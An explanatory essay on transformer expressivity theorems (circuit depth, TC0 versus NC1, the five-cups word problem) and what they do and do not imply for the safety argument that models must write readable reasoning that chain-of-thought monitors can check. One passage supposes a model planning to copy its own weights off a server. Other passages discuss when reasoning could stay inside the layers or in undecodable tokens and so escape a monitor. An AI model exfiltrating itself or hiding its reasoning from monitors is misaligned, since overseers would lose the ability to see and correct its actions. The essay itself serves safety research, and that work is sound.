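# What transformer expressivity theorems do and do not imply about the need for reasoning tokens

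## The argument from circuit depth to written reasoning

Transformer expressivity theory studies which problems a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can solve in principle, regardless of its training. Its best-known results come from circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. Roughly, these results show that a single run of a transformer can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, and that a transformer can solve more if it first writes intermediate text. People who work on AI safety often cite these results to argue that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks, where others can read it. That conclusion needs several premises besides the theorems, and some of them have much more support than others.

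### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard description, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out formally, the network first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does two things at every position. An operation called attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text: position $i$ receives a weighted sum

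$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when position $j$ holds something that matches what position $i$ is looking up. A small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The sum runs only over $j \le i$ because, in models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

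A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. Each layer computes all positions at the same time, so a longer input makes the computation wider but doesn't add layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 5's output can feed layer 6, at the same position or a later one, but it can't reach layer 4 in the same pass.

Generation gets around this. The model appends each new token to the text and runs again on the longer text. If $F$ is the function that one pass computes, the first new token is $w_{n+1} = F(w_1 \ldots w_n)$, the next is $w_{n+2} = F(w_1 \ldots w_{n+1})$, and so on. Each new token carries information from the top of the network back to the bottom. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that an answer that comes after $T$ generated tokens can depend on $T$ passes in sequence, while an immediate answer depends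 on one. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer, make heavy use of this. The text between question and answer is called the chain of thought, or the chain, and its tokens are called reasoning tokens.

### Circuits and the classes they define

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of bits from the inputs or earlier gates, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route that a signal can take through it, which is also the number of steps the circuit needs if every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready. Besides the usual AND, OR and NOT gates, a circuit may have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count in very few steps.

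A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The theory is about how the size and depth of these circuits grow with $n$. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of $n$, and constant depth if the depth does not grow with $n$.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem | Is it smaller than the class below? |
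|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates | adding two binary numbers | yes, proved |
| TC0 | the same, with majority gates as well | multiplying two binary numbers | conjectured |
| NC1 | depth proportional to $\log n$, gates with two inputs | evaluating a logical formula | conjectured |
| L | a program whose working memory is proportional to $\log n$ | deciding whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way links | conjectured |
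| P | a program whose running time is polynomial in $n$ | evaluating a given circuit of any depth | |

Each class contains the ones above it if a simple program can construct the circuits. The proved separation is between AC0 and TC0. TC0 circuits can compute majority and parity (whether the number of ones is odd), which both depend on counting, but AC0 circuits can compute neither. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) notes that no polynomial-time problem is known unconditionally to lie outside TC0, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

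Proven circuit lower bounds are much weaker than what researchers believe to be true. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that no strong lower bounds are known even for depth-three threshold circuits, which are close relatives of majority circuits. For circuits of unrestricted depth, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves that a specific problem needs at least about $N(\log N)^{\eta}$ gates for some small positive $\eta$. This bound is barely more than linear, whereas polynomial size permits any fixed power of $N$.

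Any statement that a problem is open now needs a date, though. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and had shown that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would surprise few people in the field. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes that separation as widely believed but unproven, and one of the candidate problems it lists for proving it is a kind of puzzle that is easy to set up with cups.

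### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, giving BACDE, then those in positions 2 and 3, giving BCADE, then 3 and 5, giving BCEDA, and finally 1 and 2 again, giving CBEDA. A person would follow this one swap at a time, and so would a model that writes out the row after every swap. The order of the swaps matters, since reversing the first two would give CABDE instead of BCADE.

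Mathematicians treat such moves as elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The word problem of a group is to compute the product $g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n$ of a sequence of its elements, however long. For the cups, that product is the net rearrangement. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that every rearrangement is a combination of swaps, so a list of swaps can represent any instance of the puzzle.

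Many ordinary tasks contain this puzzle. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of a short program that swaps entries of a list and a story in which five people trade coins. They also prove that chess contains it if the record of the game gives only each move's starting and ending squares, because from a suitable starting position, sequences of moves can rearrange five pieces in any way.

Instead of working through a list of swaps from first to last, one can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one result remains. Each round halves the list, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds. Each combination is a small fixed computation, so the whole procedure has depth proportional to $\log n$ and lies in NC1. Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem for five cups is as hard as anything in NC1, in the sense that a constant-depth, polynomial-size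 circuit family for it, with majority gates allowed, would yield one for every problem in NC1. Nobody has found such a family, and hardly anyone expects to.

The rearrangements of five objects form the group S5, which has 120 elements. Half of them can be made with an even number of swaps, and these form the group A5. Experimenters often compare A5 with Z60, the group of additions modulo 60. Adding in Z60 is like moving a hand forward around a dial with sixty marks. The order of the moves does not affect where the hand ends up, so a TC0 circuit can find the final position by counting how often each move occurs. Both groups have 60 elements, so a random guess is right one time in sixty for either, and any difference in difficulty must come from how the elements combine.

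A5 is hard only partly because order matters. Order also matters in the group A4 × Z5, which has 60 elements like A5, but a constant-depth circuit exists for it. A4 × Z5 is solvable, meaning that it breaks up into layers that are each commutative (indifferent to order), and a circuit can work through the fixed number of layers by counting. A5 is the smallest group that does not break up in this way. The rearrangements of a set of cups form a solvable group only when there are four cups or fewer.

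### The claim that hard tasks need written thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should preserve and use the chance to read what models write before the models act. This position paper, by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is the best-known statement of the safety argument. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads the chain and flags signs of an intent to misbehave, so that a developer can block the action or examine it more closely. This works only if the reasoning that reveals the intent appears in the chain.

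Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why written reasoning might help with oversight. The first is that models have a propensity to think out loud, though this can fade, for instance if training rewards shorter chains or if a model has learned that someone is watching. The second is that models need to think out loud to do some tasks. Necessity would be a much more reliable basis for oversight than propensity. If a model were planning to copy its own weights off a server and could not work out the plan within its layers, it would have to put some of the plan into text, even if it were strongly disposed to hide it.

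"Chain of Thought Monitorability" argues that because information flows only one way through a transformer's layers, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must at some point pass through generated tokens. It cites an expressivity theorem to show that generating these tokens makes transformers more powerful. From this it derives the "externalized reasoning property": if a task is "sufficiently difficult", a transformer must keep its intermediate results in the chain of thought, which serves as its working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. The paper cautions that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the chain, that tokens could come to carry meanings people cannot decode, and that it is an open question whether the gravest harms require difficult reasoning. It also predicts that fewer tasks will qualify as models learn to do more within their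 layers.

The strength of the claim depends on what "sufficiently difficult" means. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak explains the phrase as meaning tasks that an agent could not complete without a chain. On that reading, the chain is necessary by definition, though that does not make it readable, and the interesting question is which real tasks are difficult in this sense. Circuit complexity looks like the obvious place to find out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses "opaque serial depth" for the longest serial computation a system can do between points at which it produces interpretable text. It makes the connection to circuit complexity explicit, saying that a chain should be necessary for tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. It adds that the existence of polynomial-time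 problems that low-depth circuits cannot solve rests on widely believed conjectures.

### The inference in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. One forward pass of a fixed transformer is a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size.
2. Some task lies outside what such circuits can compute.
3. So no fixed transformer does that task on all inputs of all lengths without generated tokens.
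4. The inputs that a real model meets are covered by this.
5. So the model must write steps, and those steps carry its reasoning.

Step 1 is a theorem, given certain assumptions about how precisely the network stores its numbers. Step 2 is proved for AC0 circuits and conjectured for TC0 circuits, with the five cups as the standard candidate. Together they imply step 3, that for every transformer there is some input length at which it gets at least one input wrong. There must be infinitely many such lengths, because a slightly larger circuit could store the right answers for any finite number of exceptions. But the theorem does not establish how long the shortest one is, and it guarantees only one wrong answer at each. He and colleagues call a task "inherently serial" if no shallow circuit family computes it on every input, and they observe that a shallow circuit may still succeed on all but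 a vanishing fraction of the inputs to such a task.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which people often assume without noticing. One argument that has circulated on internet forums uses two blanks for a language model to fill in. The first is the last word of "the United States of". The second is the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code, 500 times to a six-character string. According to the argument, no language model can ever fill in the second blank directly, because it requires a great deal of computation and the model does the same amount for either blank.

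The premise about equal computation is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. Applying SHA-1 to one short string 500 times is a computation of fixed size, so some network with enough layers can do it in one pass. The limit applies only if the number of repetitions grows while the network stays the same. The conclusion may well hold for every model in use, since each application of SHA-1 takes 80 rounds, which makes 40,000 in all, and there is no known way to skip them. But this argument compares the number of steps in a particular task with the number of layers in a particular model. It does not rely on a theorem about all input lengths, and the same comparison could give the opposite result for a task with fewer steps or a known shortcut.

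Step 5 contains two claims, that the model needs generated tokens to get the right answer and that those tokens express its reasoning in plain words. Only the first follows from steps 1 to 4. For the second, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models trained on huge amounts of human text tend to use the chain much as people use language. This is evidence about current models and how developers make them, and it doesn't depend on circuit complexity.

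## What one forward pass can compute

The proof that one forward pass is a constant-depth circuit is fairly short, and its steps show which features of a transformer it relies on. The version people usually cite, from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), assumes log precision, which means that on an input of $n$ tokens, the vector at each position and every intermediate result fit into $c \log n$ bits, for some constant $c$.

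### One layer as a circuit

Let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$ when a layer begins. Attention computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j} \frac{s(h_i, h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j} s(h_i, h_j),$$

and the layer then outputs $f(a_i, h_i)$. Here $s$ is the matching score behind the attention weights. In a standard transformer it is the exponential of a dot product, and dividing by $Z_i$ makes the weights add up to one. This combination of exponentials and division is the softmax function. The function $f$ stands for the small network that follows attention (the feed-forward network), along with layer normalization, which rescales the vector. If a layer has several attention heads, each head computes its own $a_i$, and $f$ takes all of them as input.

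Apart from the two sums, every operation here takes only a few vectors as input, and their total number of bits is proportional to $\log n$. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can store the whole function as a table. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 only when that input is present. For each bit of the answer, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the inputs that make that bit 1. NOT gates supply the negated input bits that the AND gates need, so any such function has a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size.

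Merrill and Sabharwal build the layer from these parts. One set of tables computes $s(h_i, h_j)$ for all pairs of positions at once, in depth 3. An addition circuit, of some depth $d_\oplus$, computes $Z_i$. More tables compute the weighted vectors (depth 3), another addition circuit adds them up (depth $d_\oplus$), and a last set of tables applies $f$ (depth 3). A layer therefore has depth $9 + 2d_\oplus$. Turning the tokens into vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

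$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

This formula does not depend on the length $n$. If the addition circuit had depth 10, an 80-layer model would be a circuit of depth 2,323 whether the input had a thousand tokens or a billion. A longer input needs more and larger tables, but they are all in parallel, so they add no depth.

The proof puts no restriction on $s$ and $f$ except that they work on few bits. The version with uniform circuits, explained below, also limits the memory needed to compute them. The bound therefore still applies if the attention function is changed or the feed-forward network is better designed. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

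The tables are only a device for the proof. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and a table for it would need $2^{65536}$ rows. That counts as polynomial size only because the term describes how size grows with $n$. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, avoids the tables by using circuits for the arithmetic. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can add or compare two long numbers, or find the largest of $n$ numbers. The standard constant-depth circuits for multiplying, dividing, or adding up $n$ numbers also use majority gates. A dot product consists of multiplications and a sum. For the exponential in the softmax, Chiang splits off a power of two and approximates the rest by the first terms of the series $\sum_i r^i / i!$. The circuit computes all the terms at once and then adds them.

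Chiang uses a circuit by Hesse and colleagues that multiplies $n$ numbers together in constant depth. A person would multiply them one at a time, so the fact that a task looks serial is weak evidence that it lies outside TC0.

### Why the sums need majority gates

Suppose attention gives every position the same weight and the values are single bits. The sum is then the number of ones in the input. The last binary digit of that number is the parity of the input, and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, so they cannot compute this sum either.

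Majority gates make it easy to add $n$ bits. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether at least $k$ of the $n$ bits are 1, and $n$ such gates can test this for every $k$ at once. The count is exactly $k$ if the test for $k$ succeeds and the test for $k+1$ fails. Each binary digit of the count is the OR of these exact-count tests over the values of $k$ that have a 1 in that place. A classical construction extends this to adding $n$ numbers of $n$ bits each.

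Computers store most numbers in a neural network as floating-point numbers, $m \cdot 2^e$, with a few bits each for the significand $m$ and the exponent $e$. Their sums can need far more bits than the numbers themselves. For example, $2^r$ and 1 are both short to write down, but $2^r + 1$ takes $r + 1$ bits. Merrill and Sabharwal rewrite all $n$ numbers as integers on a common scale, add them exactly, and cut the result back to the permitted length. This method relies on log precision, which keeps the exponents below a power of $n$ and the integers polynomially long. Chiang's proof also handles much longer exponents. It groups numbers of similar size, adds up each group, and shows that the groups other than the dominant one can affect only the rounding of the final result.

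Both proofs assume that the network adds exactly and rounds once, at the end. Computers usually round after every addition, and this changes the result.

### How many bits the numbers have

Numbering the positions of a million-token input takes 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Under log precision, the network's numbers get longer as the input does, so they can always hold such an index. Number formats used in practice have a fixed length. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) lists these formats, which include 32-bit single precision, 16-bit half precision and bfloat16, and two 8-bit formats.

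A network can easily store a 20-bit position by spreading the bits over two or three numbers, but sums are harder. Bfloat16 keeps eight significant bits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, and a running total that goes up by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256. The total gets stuck at 2,048 in half precision and at 16,777,216 in single precision.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They fix the number of bits and round after each addition, so the running total has finitely many possible values. Adding the same number to two totals never reverses their order. A total that keeps receiving the same number can therefore rise or fall until it stops changing, but it cannot cycle, as it would have to in order to keep track of odd and even. Li and colleagues prove that such sums are in AC0,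 and that a whole forward pass with constant precision is too.

*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for floating-point numbers that the network adds in increasing order. Every format has a number $k$ such that adding more than $k$ copies of a value gives the same sum as adding $k$ copies. The paper's transformers, which have no positional information, can tell whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether it contains more copies of one token than of another.

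The AC0 result depends on when the rounding happens. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) also fixes the number of bits but rounds only after computing the whole sum. Its upper bound is a logic that can express counting but is still strictly weaker than TC0. The order of the additions also matters. If a processor adds numbers in pairs and then repeatedly adds the results in pairs, it can count $2^{20}$ ones exactly even in bfloat16, since every partial sum is a power of two. Li and colleagues leave such sums to future work. For log precision with rounding at every step, they prove the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, and leave the floating-point case open.

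Chiang shows that a softmax transformer stays in TC0 even if its precision increases from logarithmically many bits to polynomially many. The same is true of transformers that compute with exact real numbers, provided that their outputs for "yes" and "no" differ by at least $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(n)}$, a gap large enough to detect with polynomially many bits.

Unbounded precision makes a difference if the feed-forward map can also be any function. Attention could then pack the whole input into one number, with a separate digit for each position, and the feed-forward map could look up the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by keeping the numbers short, and Chiang rules it out by allowing only the usual arithmetic. Early papers showed that transformers with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program. As Hahn (2019) pointed out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in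 Neural Sequence Models*, those constructions also let the network generate as many tokens as it needs, so they don't contradict these bounds.

### Hard attention, soft attention and uniform circuits

Hahn's paper was the first to prove limits of this kind. It covers both hard attention, in which each position attends only to its single best match, and the soft attention that real models compute with softmax. Hard attention is a simplification, but many heads in trained models do concentrate on a few positions. For any hard-attention transformer, Hahn shows how to fix a small share of the input bits so that they draw nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. Parity depends on every bit, so the transformer gets it wrong on some long inputs.

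Hahn proves a weaker result for soft attention. If the input has $n$ tokens, no position can receive more than a constant times $1/n$ of the attention, so changing one token changes the final vector by an amount proportional to $1/n$. The network's confidence about parity therefore falls towards chance as inputs get longer, though it can still be right every time by a shrinking margin. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy and used layer normalization to restore its confidence.

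Theorists also use a version in between, average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among all the best matches. This lets it take averages, which hard attention to a single position cannot do. Chiang's TC0 bound for average-hard attention holds with exact fractions, but it doesn't cover transformers with layer normalization.

The other technical assumption concerns how the circuits for different input lengths are related. A circuit family can have a different circuit for every length, which lets it solve even the halting problem if the $n$-th program is written as a string of $n$ ones, because the circuit for length $n$ only has to store one bit. A trained transformer is a single finite object, so a fair comparison uses uniform families, in which a simple program can work out the circuit for any $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their bound for circuits that a program can write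 down with memory proportional to $\log n$. Their *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the bound to circuits for which a program can answer any question about the gates and wires in time proportional to $\log n$. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) covers these refinements. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each length, so their classes are non-uniform. Most researchers expect that neither kind of family can solve the five-cups problem.

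### Which assumptions fit a real model

Whether a transformer can compute parity depends on these choices. One way to compute it is by counting. Attention averages the bits to get $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones, and a later layer looks up position $k$, whose encoding includes whether $k$ is odd. The lookup requires distinguishing $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$, which takes about $\log n$ bits of precision.

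| Assumptions about one forward pass | Upper bound | Parity at all lengths | Five cups at all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to one position, any precision | AC0 | impossible | impossible |
| Softmax, fixed number of bits, rounding after each addition | AC0 | impossible | impossible |
| Softmax, bits proportional to $\log n$, one rounding per sum | TC0 | possible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
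| Softmax, polynomially many bits, one rounding per sum | TC0 | possible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Average-hard attention, exact fractions | TC0 | possible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Constant precision is the literally accurate assumption for a real model, because the model's number format stays the same when the input gets longer. The resulting AC0 bound rules out the five-cup problem without relying on any conjecture, but it also rules out the problem with two cups. If each step either swaps two cups or leaves them alone, their final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, which is parity. The bound applies to the cups because a network with fixed precision can't keep an exact count once the input is long enough. It therefore provides little information about long chains of dependent steps, which are the subject of the argument for written reasoning.

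A transformer also need not lose count at the lengths people use. Processors commonly keep running sums in 32 bits even when they store the results in 16, and a single-precision sum can count past sixteen million. For inputs of up to a million tokens, log precision is probably the better idealisation, because the numbers have enough bits to index and count the positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists commonly use it. They also note that with a constant number of bits, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over longer and longer inputs, and the theory becomes less useful for telling designs apart.

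Under log precision, the TC0 bound is essentially the best possible. Li and colleagues show that if vector width can grow polynomially with input length, log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0, just as constant-precision ones can compute everything in AC0. For fixed-width vectors, the results are partial. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with $2d$ layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth $d$ written out in its input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that constant-depth transformers can simulate every uniform TC0 family if the input includes enough extra positions to work in. Trying to prove a smaller upper bound is therefore unlikely to exclude more tasks. Excluding a task means showing that it lies outside TC0, and the conjectures are used in that step.

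### What depends on a conjecture

The argument that a transformer cannot evaluate logical formulas in one pass depends, like the argument about the five cups, on TC0 being smaller than NC1. Chiang contrasts evaluating a formula such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1) with checking whether it is well formed. A transformer can do the check in one pass because it comes down to matching brackets, but deciding whether the formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1.

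The conjecture settles the matter for the regular languages, the yes-or-no questions that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can answer by reading the input once from left to right. Each is either solvable by constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number, or as hard as anything in NC1. Chiang notes that average-hard-attention transformers with suitable position encodings can recognise all the easier languages. If TC0 differs from NC1, they can recognise none of the others.

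Some tasks can be excluded on weaker assumptions than that TC0 differs from NC1. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study whether two points in a network are connected, and they assume only that TC0 does not contain all of L. On that assumption they also show that a majority vote over polynomially many constant-length chains does hardly better than chance, because taking the vote is itself a TC0 computation. Merrill and Sabharwal list tasks whose exclusion requires only that TC0 differs from P, such as Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of if-then rules is free of contradiction. Since NC1 lies inside L and L inside P, each of these assumptions is safer than the one before. Horn satisfiability could therefore still be outside TC0 even if someone found a TC0 circuit for the five cups.

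Log-precision transformers cannot solve at least one natural problem in one forward pass, and the proof relies on no conjecture. The problem is computing the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Allender proved in 1999 that no TC0 family with the strict, log-time form of uniformity computes it, and log-precision transformers belong to that class. This does not help much in determining when a model needs reasoning tokens, because the permanent is so hard that almost nobody expects a polynomial number of them to be enough either.

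Unconditional results about easier tasks are rare because proving them can require new circuit lower bounds. Hahn observed that proving that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas would also separate TC0 from NC1. Known lower bounds for TC0 circuits of depth $d$ reach only about $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires, for some constant $c > 1$, which is far too weak because simulating a single attention layer already takes at least about $n^2$ wires.

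### A lower bound without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, overcame this obstacle for decoders, the transformers that generate text and attend only backwards. The obstacle remains for encoders, where every position can attend to every other.

The task is to look things up in a series of tables, where each answer determines where to look next. With two tables, the input contains a large table $z_2$, then a smaller table $z_1$, then a starting value $z_0$, and finally a query $w$. The model has to find

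$$i_1 = z_1(z_0), \qquad i_2 = z_2(w, i_1)$$

and output $i_2$. With $L$ tables there are $L$ lookups, and each one after the first also uses its own part of the query. The tables come in reverse order, so that the one needed last stands first.

A three-layer decoder can solve the two-table version. In the first layer, the position that holds $z_0$ looks up $i_1$. In the second, the position that holds $w$ fetches $i_1$ from that position. In the third, it looks up $i_2$ in the large table. With only two layers, no layer is left for the last lookup, and the earlier positions cannot do it in advance. They cannot attend to $w$, so they would have to prepare an answer for every value $w$ might have, which is too much to fit into their vectors.

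Chen and colleagues prove that this is a real limit for any number of tables. Let $H$ be the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ the dimension of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. A decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve the task with $L$ tables if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With $L + 1$ layers, a decoder can solve the task even if $Hdp$ grows only as a power of $\log n$. An encoder needs a number of layers proportional to $\log L$, because all its positions can attend to the query. The bound holds even for arbitrary feed-forward maps, so it limits how information travels through the network, not how much each position can compute.

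The proof treats the transformer as a conversation in $L$ rounds between players in a line, each holding one part of the input. In each round, players receive short messages only from those holding earlier parts, so no player learns anything about later parts. Chen and colleagues construct, round by round, large sets of tables that the later players cannot distinguish using the messages they have received. After $L$ rounds, the last player must give the same answer for two tables that require different answers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had shown earlier that a single layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is larger than the layer's parameters.

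The theorem is weaker support than it may sound for the claim that hard tasks need written reasoning. It gives a different task for each number of layers, and one more layer is always enough to solve that task. Every task in the family is therefore in TC0, and none is inherently serial. The theorem also applies only to inputs far longer than any real one. A model with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 2^{17}$, and even with only two layers, its inputs would need at least $2^{4352}$ tokens for the theorem to apply. Chen and colleagues do establish, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that generated tokens can replace layers. A single-layer decoder can solve the task with $L$ tables if it writes down the result of each lookup.

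## What generated steps add, and how many are needed

Generated tokens let each pass build on the results of earlier ones. If one pass is a circuit of depth $D$, a model that writes $T$ tokens before its answer runs $T+1$ of these circuits one after another, so the whole computation can be up to $(T+1)D$ deep. For the 80-layer model with a depth of 2,323, a thousand tokens raise this limit to more than two million. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the transformer's "effective depth" and notes that it grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

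Only the generated token carries information from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Later passes can also attend to the vectors that earlier passes computed, but this never brings a result down to a lower layer. A computation that must send more than 17 bits back to the bottom layer has to spread them over several tokens.

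### The cups, one token at a time

Suppose the model has one token for each of the 120 arrangements of five cups. After reading the four swaps of the earlier example, it writes BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA and CBEDA. To write BCEDA, it needs only the arrangement it has just written (BCADE) and the third swap (positions 3 and 5). With 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The same table works at every step, and one feed-forward network can hold it.

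The harder part is finding the right swap in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how attention can do it. Let a marker stand at the start of the input, with the value 1, while all other tokens have the value 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the marker and the tokens before position $j$ gets the average $1/j$, which identifies the position. At step $k$ of the chain, a head that looks only at the marker and the tokens generated so far gets $1/k$ in the same way. The model now has to attend to the input position where the two numbers agree. It turns each number $x$ into a vector of length one,

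$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}},$$

which is a rescaling that layer normalization can perform. The dot product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$ equals 1 if $x = y$ and is smaller otherwise, so a head that picks the best match lands exactly on swap number $k$.

The cup example generalises to any machine with a fixed amount of memory. Such a machine has a finite table of states and transitions, and a transformer can run it by writing one state per input token. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that $n+1$ generated tokens are enough to recognise any regular language, where $n$ is the input length. If TC0 differs from NC1, there are some regular languages that log-precision transformers cannot recognise in one pass, so a chain about as long as the input adds expressive power.

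### Turing machines and circuits

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a head that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. A language model cannot overwrite its earlier text the way the machine overwrites its tape, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records what changed in one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written, and the direction the head moved.

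The transformer then has to work out which symbol the head is reading. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's outline, it adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol written then. If the head has never been there, the cell still has its original content. The matching trick from the cups finds the earlier visits, and a small extra term in the attention score gives the latest one the highest score. Simulating $t$ steps of the machine this way takes $t$ tokens, plus those that spell out the result.

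The proof assumes that attention is average-hard and excludes the current position, and that layer normalization is applied to a chosen part of each vector. Standard models have none of these three features, although the last is only a slight generalization of normal practice. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 result that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can simulate any Turing machine given log precision and no limit on the length of the chain.

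Li and colleagues simulate circuits instead. They number the gates so that each one comes after its inputs, and the chain lists the gate values in that order. Take a circuit with inputs $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, a third gate that negates $x_1$, and a fourth that computes the AND of $x_2$ and the third. The chain is 1, 1, and its last token is the answer. Each token's position encoding stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, and the feed-forward network combines them. So $T$ tokens are enough for any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep it is. This works even when the transformer stores each number in a constant number of bits, a setting in which one pass cannot compute parity.

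In this construction, the position encodings contain the wiring diagram, and each input length has its own transformer. A trained language model has no such diagram, so it would have to get the procedure from its weights or from the prompt, and the theorem does not prove that it can.

### Ordinary arithmetic

Both simulations produce chains that few people would recognise as reasoning. Feng and colleagues study more familiar chains, which evaluate an expression with brackets or solve $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknowns, with all numbers taken modulo a fixed prime. Modulo 7, a chain for $(2+3)\times 4$ would be $5 \times 4$ and then 6. For the equations, the chain eliminates one variable at a time, as a student would.

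If TC0 differs from NC1, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly at all problem sizes, even if its width grows polynomially with the size. With a chain of thought, five layers of constant width are enough for expressions of any length, and four are enough for the equations. Feng and colleagues point out that direct answers are hard because there is no known way to do the operations in parallel with a constant-depth circuit, even though the operations take little computation. They also trained transformers on both tasks and on two textbook problems in which each partial solution builds on earlier ones. Models trained to answer directly were mostly less than 60% accurate, while models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and generalized to longer inputs.

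These chains are longer than necessary. Each line copies the rest of the expression, so the chain's length grows roughly with the square of the expression's length. A machine that keeps its intermediate results on a stack can evaluate such an expression in linear time, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, a chain of linear length exists.

### How power grows with the length of the chain

These are the main results for an input of length $n$, with lengths given up to a constant factor and times up to factors of $\log n$.

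| Tokens written | Enough for | Upper limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log n$ | everything in TC0, if the vectors can widen with $n$ | TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| $n$ | every regular language; anything a Turing machine does in linear time | time $n^2$ and memory $n$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| $n^2$ | deciding whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way links | time $n^4$ and memory $n^2$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
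| any fixed power of $n$ | everything in P | P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
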